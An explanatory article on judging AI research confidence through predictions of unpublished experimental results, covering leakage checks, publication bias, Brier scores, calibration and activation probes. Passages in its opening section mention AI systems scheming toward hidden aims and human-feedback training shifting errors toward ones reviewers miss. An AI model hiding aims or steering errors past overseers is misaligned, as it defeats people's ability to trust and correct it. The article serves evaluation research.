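# Predicting unpublished experimental results as a test of an AI's research confidence

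## What the test asks and why anyone would want it

Asking an AI system to predict unpublished experimental results tests how far its judgment about research can be trusted. A tester describes an experiment whose outcome the system cannot have read about, asks the system to predict the outcome and say how confident it is, and then compares both answers with the actual result. Researchers have built such tests for neuroscience, physics, chemistry, biology, the social sciences and machine learning. People who expect to rely on AI systems for AI safety research probably have the strongest practical reason to want these tests, because they will have to act on some conclusions they cannot check themselves.

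### Answers that nobody can check

Suppose an AI company is deciding whether to release a new model. An existing AI system reviews the safety evidence and estimates a 2% chance that the new model is pursuing some hidden aim. The company's staff can follow the argument but can't tell whether the figure is right. If they release the model because of that estimate, they are deferring to the AI system, which means acting on its judgment without being able to check it independently. Accepting a program because it passes a good set of tests is not deference, because the tests would have exposed a failure.

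*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, mainly uses "deference" to mean that AI systems do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, manage outside risks and make the strategic decisions. The essay also describes partial deference, in which people keep the work in some domains, and task-by-task deference, which it predicts will matter well before anyone hands over everything. A prediction test is likely to be most useful for task-by-task deference, because a tester can match the questions to the task.

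Plenty of alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) doesn't require anyone to defer to an AI's judgment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten known failures. Public benchmarks or automated auditing tools measured whether the methods worked, so nobody had to rely on the agents' own claims. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The paper warns, though, that its results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

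In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute worry about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Estimating the probability that the next AI system is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective) depends on several such tasks, because the evidence is indirect and its pieces share assumptions. In physics, a later experiment usually corrects a bad estimate, but here the correction might come only after the company had deployed a dangerous system. Human approval of the estimate is also weak evidence that it is right, because training an AI on human feedback shifts its errors toward those that reviewers miss.

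A commenter on Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* illustrates the difficulty with the everyday case of asking an AI whether a paper lacks some key conceptual piece. A researcher can usually verify a gap the AI names, but has nothing to verify if the AI replies that the paper looks good.

So the evidence has to come from questions whose answers the tester has or will get. Redwood Research suggests using unpublished research, and names two organisations that hold some, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk. An AI could try to reproduce their findings or improve on them. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, Clymer (2025) proposes withholding training data from after 2020 and testing whether AI agents then forecast better than people and rediscover the key results of major fields. His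 standard for deferring to an AI is that its process should reach better conclusions than people would otherwise have reached. This is why most of these tests put the same questions to human specialists.

### What counts as an answer, and as not having seen it

A prediction's ground truth is the recorded outcome the tester scores it against, but some tests of research judgment have no ground truth. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose between AI safety research proposals and scored them by agreement with experienced researchers. On 92 pairs, they estimate human agreement at 77%, and Anthropic's model Fable 5 reached 60%. This score measures how much a model shares the researchers' preferences, so if the researchers misjudge which proposal is better, a model gains marks by making the same mistake. Scoring against a recorded outcome avoids this problem because it can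 show that the researchers were wrong.

A recorded outcome can be misleading. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, note that a single neuroscience study can be noisy and may not replicate. A model that correctly expects no effect loses marks when a study finds one by chance. This probably matters less over many questions, but it still limits the best attainable score.

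The same paper distinguishes backward-looking tests, which require a model to recall or reason from accepted facts, from forward-looking tests, which require it to predict a new result. Most tests of language models are backward-looking. Whether a question is forward-looking also depends on when the model was trained, because a model trained last winter has to predict a neuroscience finding published last spring, whereas one trained this summer may have already seen it.

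Testers therefore need to know a model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data is supposed to contain nothing. They sometimes get this date wrong. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research?* asked models to guess experiments hidden from them in 2026 safety papers, and at first claimed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had memorised one of the papers. A reader pointed out that Anthropic had released the model in October 2025, before the paper came out in December, and the post's author conceded that he had reported wrong cutoff dates. This mistake exaggerated the danger, but a mistake in the other direction would let a remembered answer pass as a forecast. The general name for the problem is leakage, which covers any route by which the answer, or a strong hint of it, reaches the model before it predicts, such as an early preprint, a web search or the wording of the question.

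### Where unpublished results come from

An unpublished result is one that was not public when the developer trained the model. Researchers may have published it later or kept it private, or they may not have run the experiment yet. The three cases differ considerably in cost and in how long the tester has to wait.

Results that appeared after the cutoff are the most plentiful, and their answers are available immediately, but turning papers into fair questions is expensive. For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) built 405 questions from physics, chemistry and biology papers that came out after 31 March 2025. The work took $336,000 and 7,380 hours of expert time, or roughly $830 and 18 hours a question. Such questions also become less useful for testing later models, whose training data may include the papers. Clymer proposes moving the cutoff back, which makes years of known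 results usable at once without a search for new papers. This requires training a model on the older data, and the test then measures that model rather than the one a company would want to rely on.

Held-back results are ones that somebody has already obtained and deliberately keeps private. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested a prediction system on ideas from conference papers and on broadly similar unpublished material, consisting of novel research ideas, some of them generated by an AI agent. With held-back results, the tester can score predictions immediately and reuse the questions on later models as long as the results stay private. But someone must pay for the experiments and delay publishing them, so the sets tend to be small. Unpublished conceptual research of the kind Redwood Research has in mind is easier to obtain, since the work is already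 done. However, its ground truth is weaker, because a private essay on AI strategy records what its authors concluded, and a model that disagrees with them may be right.

Experiments that nobody has run yet protect best against leaks, because their results don't exist yet. But the tester has to pay for the whole experiment and wait for it to finish. The wait can be short in machine learning, where many experiments need only computer time, while a field trial in social science may take years. The tester also has to hide the prediction from whoever runs the experiment, because knowing it might bias them for or against it, and has to count the experiments that failed or that the team abandoned.

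### Why test confidence as well as accuracy

Suppose two models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about experiments and get 60 right. The first gives every answer a 60% chance of being correct. The second gives 90% to 20 of its answers, 18 of which are right, and slightly over 50% to the other 80, 42 of which are right. A researcher who acts only on the second model's 20 confident answers will be wrong twice, and can run the other 80 experiments. Any 20 answers from the first model will include about eight errors, and its confidence levels give no sign of which they are.

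The first model states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, so it has perfect calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. It lacks discrimination, the tendency to give higher confidence to the predictions that turn out right. A model can also have discrimination without calibration. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' probabilities for individual cases were typically poorly calibrated, often consistently too high or too low across a whole domain. In many tasks, though, more extreme probabilities went with more accurate answers, so the probabilities still helped in deciding when to ignore the model. A user with some past outcomes can correct a steady bias, but confidence that bears no relation to being right is much harder to make useful.

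In *SciPredict*, models and human experts were similarly accurate, with models scoring from 14% to 26% and experts about 20%. Sehwag and colleagues also asked both to rate how feasible it was to predict each outcome without doing the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. A laboratory could have used the experts' ratings, but not the models', to decide which experiments to skip. The models included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which newer ones have since replaced, so the finding describes that generation. In neuroscience, however, Luo and colleagues found that accuracy rose with confidence for every model they tried, though they inferred confidence from the probability the model assigned to each text and did not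 ask for a rating. A tester therefore has to measure whether a particular model's confidence is lower where it is more often wrong.

Confidence matters even more in safety assessments, because the final result Bowkis and colleagues want from an automated research programme is itself a probability, which has to be calibrated as well as low.

### One experiment from start to finish

In an invented example, a research group trains a language model on examples in which a coding assistant admits that its program has failed. The group wants to know whether the honesty carries over to other work, so it measures how often the model falsely claims to have finished a long calculation. The rate is 30% before training. The group has also measured the rate after training but has not shared the result outside the group.

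The test covers every experiment the lab completed that spring, including failures and dull results, not just those with interesting outcomes. A set of only surprising results would make a sensible forecaster look worse than it is.

Next, somebody writes the question, including the size of the model, the number of training examples, how graders recognise a false claim, and the starting rate of 30%. Forecasters must predict whether the rate fell by at least five percentage points, a threshold the group sets before it sees any predictions. It is hard to give forecasters enough detail to reason from without revealing the result. The first draft says that the group "went on to check whether the improvement lasted", which gives away that there was an improvement. A colleague who does not know the result notices the phrase and cuts it.

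The AI answers yes, with a probability of 70%, and the group records the answer and the date. Ten outside researchers read the same text and give an average probability of 55%. The group then opens its file, which shows that the rate after training was 24%, a fall of six points, so the correct answer is yes. The Brier score squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The AI scores 0.09, and the researchers' average forecast scores 0.20.

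We learn almost nothing from one question, because a coin flip would be right half the time. Suppose the group repeats the exercise on 200 experiments, and the AI gets 66% right while the researchers get 61%. When the AI gives its answer a probability of 80% or more, it is right 84% of the time. Even with 200 questions, the five-point gap between the AI and the researchers could still be luck. It also matters who the researchers were and how hard they tried, because beating hurried volunteers is not very difficult. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* acknowledges that its 28 participants may not represent the strongest people in the field, and that researchers at the leading laboratories may have greater incentives, resources and time.

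The group might then reasonably let the AI rank next month's experiments on the same kind of training, where a mistake wastes an afternoon and the results will come in anyway. But a manager who has seen the 84% score now wants to accept the same AI's verdict that a new model is safe to release. None of the 200 questions was much like that one, and this time there is no recorded result to check the answer against. The contested part of the procedure is this move from a good score on questions with known answers to deferring to the AI on a question without one. Redwood Research expects tests of an AI's behaviour to give a decent amount of signal but not high assurance, even assuming the AI is not scheming.

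## Making sure the model has not seen the result

A journal's publication date is a poor guide to when a finding became available. Before a paper appears, its authors may have posted a draft, presented the result at a conference or pasted parts of the manuscript into a chatbot, and any of these could have put the finding into a model's training data. So a tester has to search for the earliest trace of each result and check what the model could look up during the test.

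### How results reach a model early

Preprints, the drafts that researchers post online before peer review, are probably the most common way for a model to have seen a result before its formal publication. A paper that a journal published in October may have been online since the previous winter. The tester should date each result by its first public version, and should search by author and subject as well as by title, because titles often change between versions. Conference abstracts are harder to find. A lab may present a finding a year before writing it up, and the abstract may appear only inside a long file of proceedings. The tester should therefore ask the authors for every talk, poster, thesis and grant report in which they mentioned the result.

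A trial registration is a public record of what researchers will measure, usually filed before the study begins. It normally contains no result, but some registries add summary results later, sometimes before any article appears. The tester therefore has to check for them and note their date. A registration may also reveal which outcome the researchers expect, and a model that has read it can repeat their guess. Giving the registration to every forecaster, human or AI, removes this advantage.

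Earlier papers that nearly state the finding are harder to deal with. If a lab reported last year that a drug slows tumours in rats and now reports the same in mice, a model can predict the mouse result without having seen it, but its success is weak evidence of ability. Checking dates won't catch this. One remedy is to have a specialist who doesn't know the outcome read the earlier papers and write down the obvious guess. The evaluators can then report how often the model does better than that guess.

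A model's stated cutoff may cover only the first and largest stage of training, after which developers train it further, possibly on newer material. Luo and colleagues list September 2022 as the cutoff for the pretraining data of Meta's Llama 2, which came out in July 2023, so Meta could have added newer material during the ten months between. They could not give a cutoff for the model from the French company Mistral, which came out in September 2023, when many of the 2023 papers in their test were probably already public. The release date is a safer limit. A tester who uses a fixed version of a model, and only results that first appeared after its release, does not need to trust the developer's account of the training data.

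None of these checks work if the system can search the web, because it can find a result that somebody posted that morning. *SciPredict* barred models from searching the web. Cutting off network access is better than asking a model not to search. If the system would have search in real use, the tester can let it search a collection of pages saved before the result came out, and log what it looks up.

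Researchers can also reveal results by using a chatbot to edit an unpublished draft, since the developer's terms may allow it to train later models on the conversation. The tester should ask everyone who handled a held-back result which AI services they used and on what terms, and should check any AI tools used to prepare the test in the same way. Luo and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 additional questions from abstracts, which did no harm because the journal had already published the abstracts. Doing the same with held-back results would send the answers to an AI company before the test began.

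Human forecasters may also have seen the result, so screening only the AI for prior exposure would favour the humans in a comparison. Luo and colleagues asked their participants whether they had come across each study before, and excluded the trials where they had.

### Looking for traces inside the model

Tracing the history of several hundred papers is slow, so a tester may prefer to check the model for signs that it has memorised them. Luo and colleagues did this for BrainBench, their test in which a model must tell a real neuroscience abstract from one with altered results.

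Their main check compares two measures of how predictable a text is. The first comes from zlib, a common file-compression program, which shortens a text by exploiting repetition inside it. The second is the model's perplexity, which measures how surprising the text is to the model. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average about as unsure of each next word or word-piece as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. For a text X, the check computes

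ratio(X) = ZLIB(X) / PPL(X)

where ZLIB(X) measures how much information remains after compression and PPL(X) is the perplexity. Take two invented passages that both compress to 800 bytes. If the model's perplexity is 10 on the first and 2 on the second, their ratios are 80 and 400. The two passages are equally hard to compress, so the second one's high ratio must come from something the model learned in training, and one possibility is that it learned the passage itself.

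For comparison, Luo and colleagues ran the check on the Gettysburg Address, which should appear many times in a large training set. The speech showed signs of memorisation, and the BrainBench abstracts did not. But the check does not reliably detect papers that appeared only once in the training data. For some models, the researchers knew which scientific articles the models had trained on. Galactica, for example, had trained on preprints from the second half of 2021 and could not have trained on those from the second half of 2023. The ratios for articles inside and outside the training data overlapped heavily.

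Luo and colleagues suspect that a model absorbs an article it sees only once as part of a general pattern and does not store the wording. They may well be right, but then a clean result is weak evidence that the model never saw the paper. Suppose the check flags 8% of the articles a model has seen and 5% of those it hasn't. If a tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has seen a paper, a clean result should lower that only to about 49%. BrainBench also doesn't require the model to have stored any wording. The model only has to rate the true abstract as slightly more likely than the altered one, and having seen the paper might be enough for that even if the ratio doesn't reveal it.

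Luo and colleagues also checked for leaked preprints by correlating each item's publication date with its difficulty. Leakage should have made papers from early 2023 easier for the models than papers from later that year, because the earlier papers' preprints were more likely to predate the cutoff. The models did no better on the earlier items. This is somewhat reassuring, but 200 items are too few to distinguish a correlation weaker than about 0.14 from zero. The check would also miss leakage that affected the whole year equally, as might happen if researchers had presented most of the findings long before.

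Controlling what a model is trained on is more convincing. Luo and colleagues trained small models from scratch on neuroscience publications from 2002 to 2022, leaving out preprints and the test items. The largest, with 774 million parameters, scored 72%, against 63% for the human experts, so a model can beat those experts without having seen the papers. The general-purpose models averaged 81%, but we can't tell from this control whether the extra nine points came from their size and broader training data or partly from leakage.

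### Google's co-scientist and the borrowed tails

José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London had held back a result of their own when they tried Google's AI co-scientist, a system of language models that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Costa first asked it about a problem in his own field and got five hypotheses that would have taken months to test. Penadés then suggested asking about something they had already solved. They had been pondering that topic for over ten years, according to Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*.

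The question concerned cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA that live in bacteria and spread with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head, which holds DNA, and a tail, which attaches to particular kinds of bacteria. Cf-PICIs can build their own heads but not tails, yet they turn up in many species. The group had found that the heads leave the cell without tails and then join tails from various phages, which lets them enter various species. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched this mechanism.

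Direct leakage seems unlikely. Costa says in *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with him and Penadés, that they had kept the manuscript secret because they were seeking a patent. Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his research, and the company said it did not, according to Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*. The group posted its findings only afterwards, on 19 February 2025. The timing matters because the co-scientist can search the web, according to Google Research. However, outsiders have to rely on the accounts of the people involved.

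The prompt may have contained hints. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, which presents the system, describes the input as "only minimal background information". *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, says the input included Costa's research question, introduction and references. A scientist who already knows the answer may write an introduction that leads towards it and cite the papers that turned out to matter. Penadés says that other AI systems failed on the same input, so the prompt evidently didn't give the answer away, but it may have narrowed the search considerably. Running the system again with only the research question would show how much the background helped.

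It is also unclear how much was left to discover. Penadés calls the problem a perfect test case because "everything was there" in earlier work. Phage biologists had known for years that the tail determines which bacteria a phage can infect, and that cells often produce spare tails. They had known for at least half a century that heads from one defective phage can combine with tails from another to form working particles. Penadés's group had published on cf-PICIs in 2023. He says they missed the answer because they assumed that only complete particles leave the cell. The co-scientist listed about 15 relevant papers to support its hypothesis about tails.

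The answer was less complete than "matched" suggests. Penadés says the system gave the overall conclusion, that the heads might bind to tails from different phages, but not how or when this happens. When the scientists asked it more about the mechanism, he thought the reply was "crap". The system did point them to the two proteins that govern which tails fit. Whether this counts as a correct prediction depends on how much detail the scorer requires, which a tester should decide before seeing the answer.

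The case is fairly good evidence that an AI system can combine published facts into an answer that specialists had missed for years. It is much weaker evidence that a system can predict experiments whose outcomes don't follow from published facts. It is also a single question, and Penadés says he would not have been interested in asking it if the system's answers to Costa had been poor.

### Two claims to the same enzymes

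On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its model Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 AI agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours and picked out 20 leads, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent noticed a string of short DNA repeats beside two genes in phages, an arrangement that resembles the bacterial defence system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Anthropic named the system ART, and its function is still unknown. Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme that one of the two genes codes for, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, so the claim to novelty rests on the repeats and a second, unexplained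 protein.

*Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the finding matched work his team had been sharing with Claude. *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* (The Insider, in Russian), citing the New York Times, reports that Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022, and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year ago from the same experimental data that Anthropic credits its AI with finding. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude, and worries that Anthropic used them to train later models.

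Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. The first point doesn't address Mestre's complaint, which concerns unpublished work. The other two do, if true, but nobody outside the company can check them. Mestre has shown that leakage was possible, but not that it happened. Both groups started from a known enzyme and, by his account, used the same data, so they could easily have reached the same result independently. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a Stanford team independently described a similar but distinct system, which makes a coincidence more plausible.

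Repeating the search with a version of Claude that Anthropic trained before Mestre uploaded his drafts might settle the matter, if that version were capable enough. Otherwise an independent auditor would have to search the training data. Someone building a prediction test can avoid the dispute by excluding any result that a contributor has shared with the developer of the model being tested.

### Expected results are easier to publish

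A model that has never seen a result can still score well by predicting the kind of result that journals tend to publish. Researchers are more likely to write up an experiment that confirmed their hypothesis, and journals are more likely to accept it. If the questions come from published papers, "the expected effect appeared" will therefore be right more often than it would be across all the experiments that were run.

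Suppose researchers run 1,000 experiments and the expected effect appears in 500. They publish 90% of these successes but only 30% of the other experiments, so 450 of the 600 published papers confirm the expected effect. A forecaster who knows nothing about the individual experiments and always predicts the expected effect would be right on 75% of the papers. Now suppose the researchers had preregistered the studies, recording their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting data, and this raised the share of unsuccessful experiments they reported to 80%. There would then be 450 confirmations among 850 reports, and the same forecaster would score 53%. If all 1,000 results were held back and used for the test, the forecaster would score 50%.

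The table compares this forecaster with two others. One correctly identifies 70% of the experiments that worked and 70% of those that didn't. The other tends to predict the expected effect, and is right on 85% of the successes and 45% of the failures.

| Forecaster | Published papers | Preregistered studies | All 1,000 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts the expected effect | 75% | 53% | 50% |
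| Equally good on successes and failures | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Leans towards the expected effect | 75% | 66% | 65% |

The forecaster that is most accurate on the full set ranks last on published papers. Testing only on published papers also distorts measures of calibration. If the first forecaster gives every prediction a 75% chance of being right, it is perfectly calibrated on the published papers but overconfident by 25 percentage points on the full set. A lab deciding whether to run an experiment needs the figure for the full set, because it doesn't yet know whether the result will be publishable.

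Preregistration stops researchers from revising their hypothesis after they see the data, which would make an unexpected result look expected. It doesn't guarantee that they report every study. Held-back results remove the bias toward experiments that found the expected effect only if the lab shares the results of every experiment it ran. Researchers have built tests on social-science experiments that were still unpublished at GPT-4's training cutoff, and on replication outcomes that SCORE, a US defence research programme, held back from forecasters. If only published papers are available, the tester can at least report the score from always predicting the expected effect, and the model's accuracy separately for experiments that found that effect and experiments that didn't.

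### A checklist for testers

- Record the exact model version and its release date, and use only results that first became public after that date or that remain private.
- Search for preprints, conference abstracts, theses and registry entries, and ask the authors what they have presented.
- Ask everyone who handled the results which AI services they used, including for writing and grading the questions.
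- Run the model without network access, or with a saved set of pages from before the result.
- Have someone who doesn't know the outcome read the full prompt for hints and write down the obvious guess from earlier papers.
- Decide in advance how closely an answer must match the result.
- Treat a failed memorisation check as a reason to drop the item, and a passed one as weak reassurance.
- Include every experiment from a defined period or registry, and report the score of always predicting the expected effect.

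## Reading and scoring the model's confidence

Once a tester is satisfied that a model has not seen the results, they have to decide how to measure its confidence. The model can state a figure, or the tester can infer one from the probabilities the model gives to words, from how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, or from the numbers it computes internally. These measures often disagree, so the tester should choose one before seeing the results. Picking the best one afterward would exaggerate how well it will do on new experiments.

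### Four measures of confidence

To get a probability or a rating from a model, a tester only needs to be able to send it text. Sehwag and colleagues relied on such ratings for SciPredict partly because companies that offer a model over the internet typically withhold the probabilities it assigns to its words. But the reply depends heavily on how the tester asks. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked small models from the Qwen2.5 family for their confidence in three formats. The models gave a number from 0 to 100, picked one of five labels running from "certain" to "no idea", and chose whether to answer or pass when a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. Formats that measured the same thing would rank the questions in roughly the same order, but the correlations between these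 three were only 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher. The models still passed on 27% of those questions, although under that scoring, answering gains points on average whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds.

Those models have at most 7 billion parameters, and stated confidence is probably more informative in stronger ones. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence with confidence computed from word probabilities in 30 models. The association was weak on average, but closer on easier questions and for stronger base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions). Cues in the prompt that suggested an attitude raised the stated figures without bringing them closer to the computed ones. It seems sensible to ask for confidence in a second format and report how much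 the scores change.

A tester who can see the model's word probabilities can also use them to measure confidence. BrainBench infers confidence from the difference in perplexity between two versions of an abstract. A tester can also show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tried this second method in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, using medical exam questions and four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. On the two larger models, it did about as well as reading the internal activations. The model's average uncertainty over each word of its reply was much less useful, and for one model it was worse than guessing. This may be partly because a model can be sure of a claim but unsure how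 to phrase it, which splits the probability between wordings such as "the rate fell" and "there was a decline". A model can also assign a higher probability to a false sentence in familiar phrasing than to a true one in awkward phrasing.

Measuring agreement means asking the model the same question many times, with some randomness, and counting how often it gives the same answer. This needs no special access, but ten answers take about ten times as much computation as one, and someone has to judge which differently worded answers mean the same thing. Agreement also depends on temperature, the setting that controls the randomness. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) raised it from 0.2 to 2.0 for a model that forecasts news events. The share of replies giving the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, while accuracy stayed near 37% over most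 of the range, so 66% agreement does not mean a 66% chance of being right. A more serious problem is that a model with a mistaken idea of how an experiment works will probably make the same mistake every time, so its agreement will be high.

An internal readout uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text. The tester therefore needs a model with public weights, or the developer's cooperation. The usual tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

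score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here the h's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) averaged the activations over questions the model went on to answer correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and used the difference between the two averages as the weights. A new question scores high if its activations lie towards the "correct" average. The probe worked fairly well with as few as 160 training questions, and with 2,560 it did as well as with all 48,540. But it can pick up anything that went with correct answers in the training questions, including features unrelated to confidence.

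### The Brier score and its parts

Suppose a model assigns probabilities to 100 claims about experiments, half of which turn out to be true. It gives 0.7 to 50 claims, of which 35 are true, and 0.3 to the other 50, of which 15 are true. The model is perfectly calibrated, because its probabilities match the observed frequencies. It also has some discrimination, because it gave the higher probability to the group with more true claims.

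The Brier score reflects both. For N claims with stated probabilities p and outcomes y, where y is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it didn't,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

In the 0.7 group, each of the 35 true claims adds 0.3² = 0.09 and each of the 15 false claims adds 0.7² = 0.49, for a total of 10.5. The 0.3 group adds the same amount, so the score is 21/100, or 0.21. If the model's answers had been 0.9 and 0.1 instead, each true claim in the first group would have added only 0.01, but each false one would have added 0.81, and the score would have been 0.25. Answering 0.5 to everything also scores 0.25, so the exaggeration would have cancelled the whole benefit of telling the groups apart.

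A standard decomposition separates the two effects:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

To compute the parts, the tester groups the claims by stated probability. Calibration error is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its claims that came true, averaged over all the claims. Resolution, which measures discrimination, is the squared gap between a group's share and the overall share, averaged in the same way. Uncertainty is r(1 − r), where r is the overall share of claims that came true. It depends only on the questions and is largest, at 0.25, when half the claims come true. If the tester groups nearby probabilities together, the parts add up only approximately.

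| Probabilities stated | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 for every claim | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The last two rows have the same Brier score, but a lab should much prefer the model that gives 0.9 and 0.1, because the lab can learn from past outcomes to read those figures as 0.7 and 0.3.

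The table's last column shows this difference. AUC, short for "area under the curve" (many papers write AUROC), is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. In the example, a true claim has a 70% chance of being in the higher group and a false claim has a 70% chance of being in the lower one. The true claim ranks higher in 49% of pairs and ties in 42%, so the AUC is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. Because AUC depends only on the order of the stated probabilities, replacing every 0.7 with 0.9 doesn't change it.

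AUC also depends on whether the tester ranks claims or predictions. A model that gives a claim a 0.3 probability of being true is predicting with 70% confidence that it is false. The model in the first row therefore made 100 predictions, all with 70% confidence, and 70 were right. Its probabilities help separate true claims from false ones, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong predictions, so the AUC for ranking predictions is 0.50. Studies of probes usually report this second kind of AUC, which isn't comparable with an AUC for ranking claims.

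### What to compare the score with

A constant answer of 0.5 always scores 0.25, which is a convenient baseline but often too easy to beat. If 80% of the experiments in a test find the expected effect, someone who says 0.8 every time scores 0.16. A model that scores 0.20 on that test beats the 0.25 baseline but does worse than someone who knows only the base rate.

The base rate has to come from earlier results, and it can shift. In the replicability challenge run by the Center for Open Science (COS), 52% and 55% of claims replicated in the first two rounds and 46% in the third. Always answering 0.55 in the third round would have scored about 0.256, slightly worse than always answering 0.5, so both baselines are worth reporting. Beating them may still not be enough for practical use. COS wants automated predictions of replication to score consistently below 0.20, which the 0.7-and-0.3 model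 just misses.

Many papers report expected calibration error (ECE) instead of or alongside the Brier score. To calculate it, researchers group predictions into ranges of stated confidence, take the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each range, and average the gaps, giving more weight to ranges with more predictions. Always stating the base rate gives a perfect ECE of zero, so a low ECE can mean very little. For example, in a study by Ghosh and colleagues, models answered 28% of 842 questions correctly. After rescaling to fit past outcomes, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037, and agreement among ten answers had an ECE of 0.070. But agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171, while always stating the base rate would have scored about 0.20. Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the base rate, and in nine of the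 ten combinations of model and test it never went above 0.5.

Papers also use the word "calibrated" loosely. Sehwag and colleagues credit their human experts with "strong calibration" because the experts' accuracy rose with their feasibility ratings. In their neuroscience paper, Luo and colleagues write in a heading that models and experts "are calibrated", but in the abstract they claim only that confident answers were more likely to be correct. Accuracy that rises with confidence shows discrimination, not calibration. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.90, 50% when it gives 0.95 and 70% when it gives 0.99. Its accuracy rises steadily, but it is badly overconfident throughout. A difference in perplexity isn't a probability, so nobody can check its calibration until they have converted it into one. Readers can check a claim of calibration by looking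 for a comparison between stated probabilities and observed frequencies on the same scale.

### Validating a probe

To build a probe for research predictions, the tester has the model predict the outcomes of perhaps 2,000 experiments whose results are known, marks each prediction right or wrong, and trains the probe to distinguish right predictions from wrong ones using the model's activations. The training label determines what the probe measures. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, trained their probes to predict whether a model would give consistent answers, so a high score from one of them isn't direct evidence that the answer is right.

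Experimental results that appeared after the model's training cutoff are better material for training the probe, though they are scarcer. The model will remember some results that were public before the cutoff, so the probe may learn to detect recall, which would not help with an unpublished result. The tester should also keep every version of a question on the same side of the split between training and test data, as Mishra and colleagues did. Otherwise, the probe can score well by recognising questions from its training data.

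The next step is to check that the probe isn't relying on something trivial. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used a probe to predict whether a model's program would pass its tests, with an AUC of 0.88. Prompt length alone gave 0.66, so a good part of the probe's apparent success was possible without looking inside the model. Ghosh and colleagues compared their probes with a classifier given only which words the question contained. At the earliest layer where a probe became informative, it failed to beat the word-based classifier in 12 of 24 combinations of model and test, including 9 of the 11 on factual recall. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) uses a harder comparison, in which the rival classifier is given the model's word probabilities and stated confidence. A probe that can't beat this classifier adds nothing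 to what an outsider could measure. Another useful check is to train a probe on randomly shuffled labels, which should bring its AUC down to about 0.5.

The tester then freezes everything, including the weights, the layer, the position in the text and any formula that turns scores into probabilities. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) fits every step of its procedure without the held-out data. Choosing even one setting on the test questions can change the findings. When Mishra and colleagues compared writing styles, they picked the best layer on the test questions and found that AUC fell by about 0.10 when the style changed. Under other rules for choosing the layer, the fall ranged from 0.08 to 0.16.

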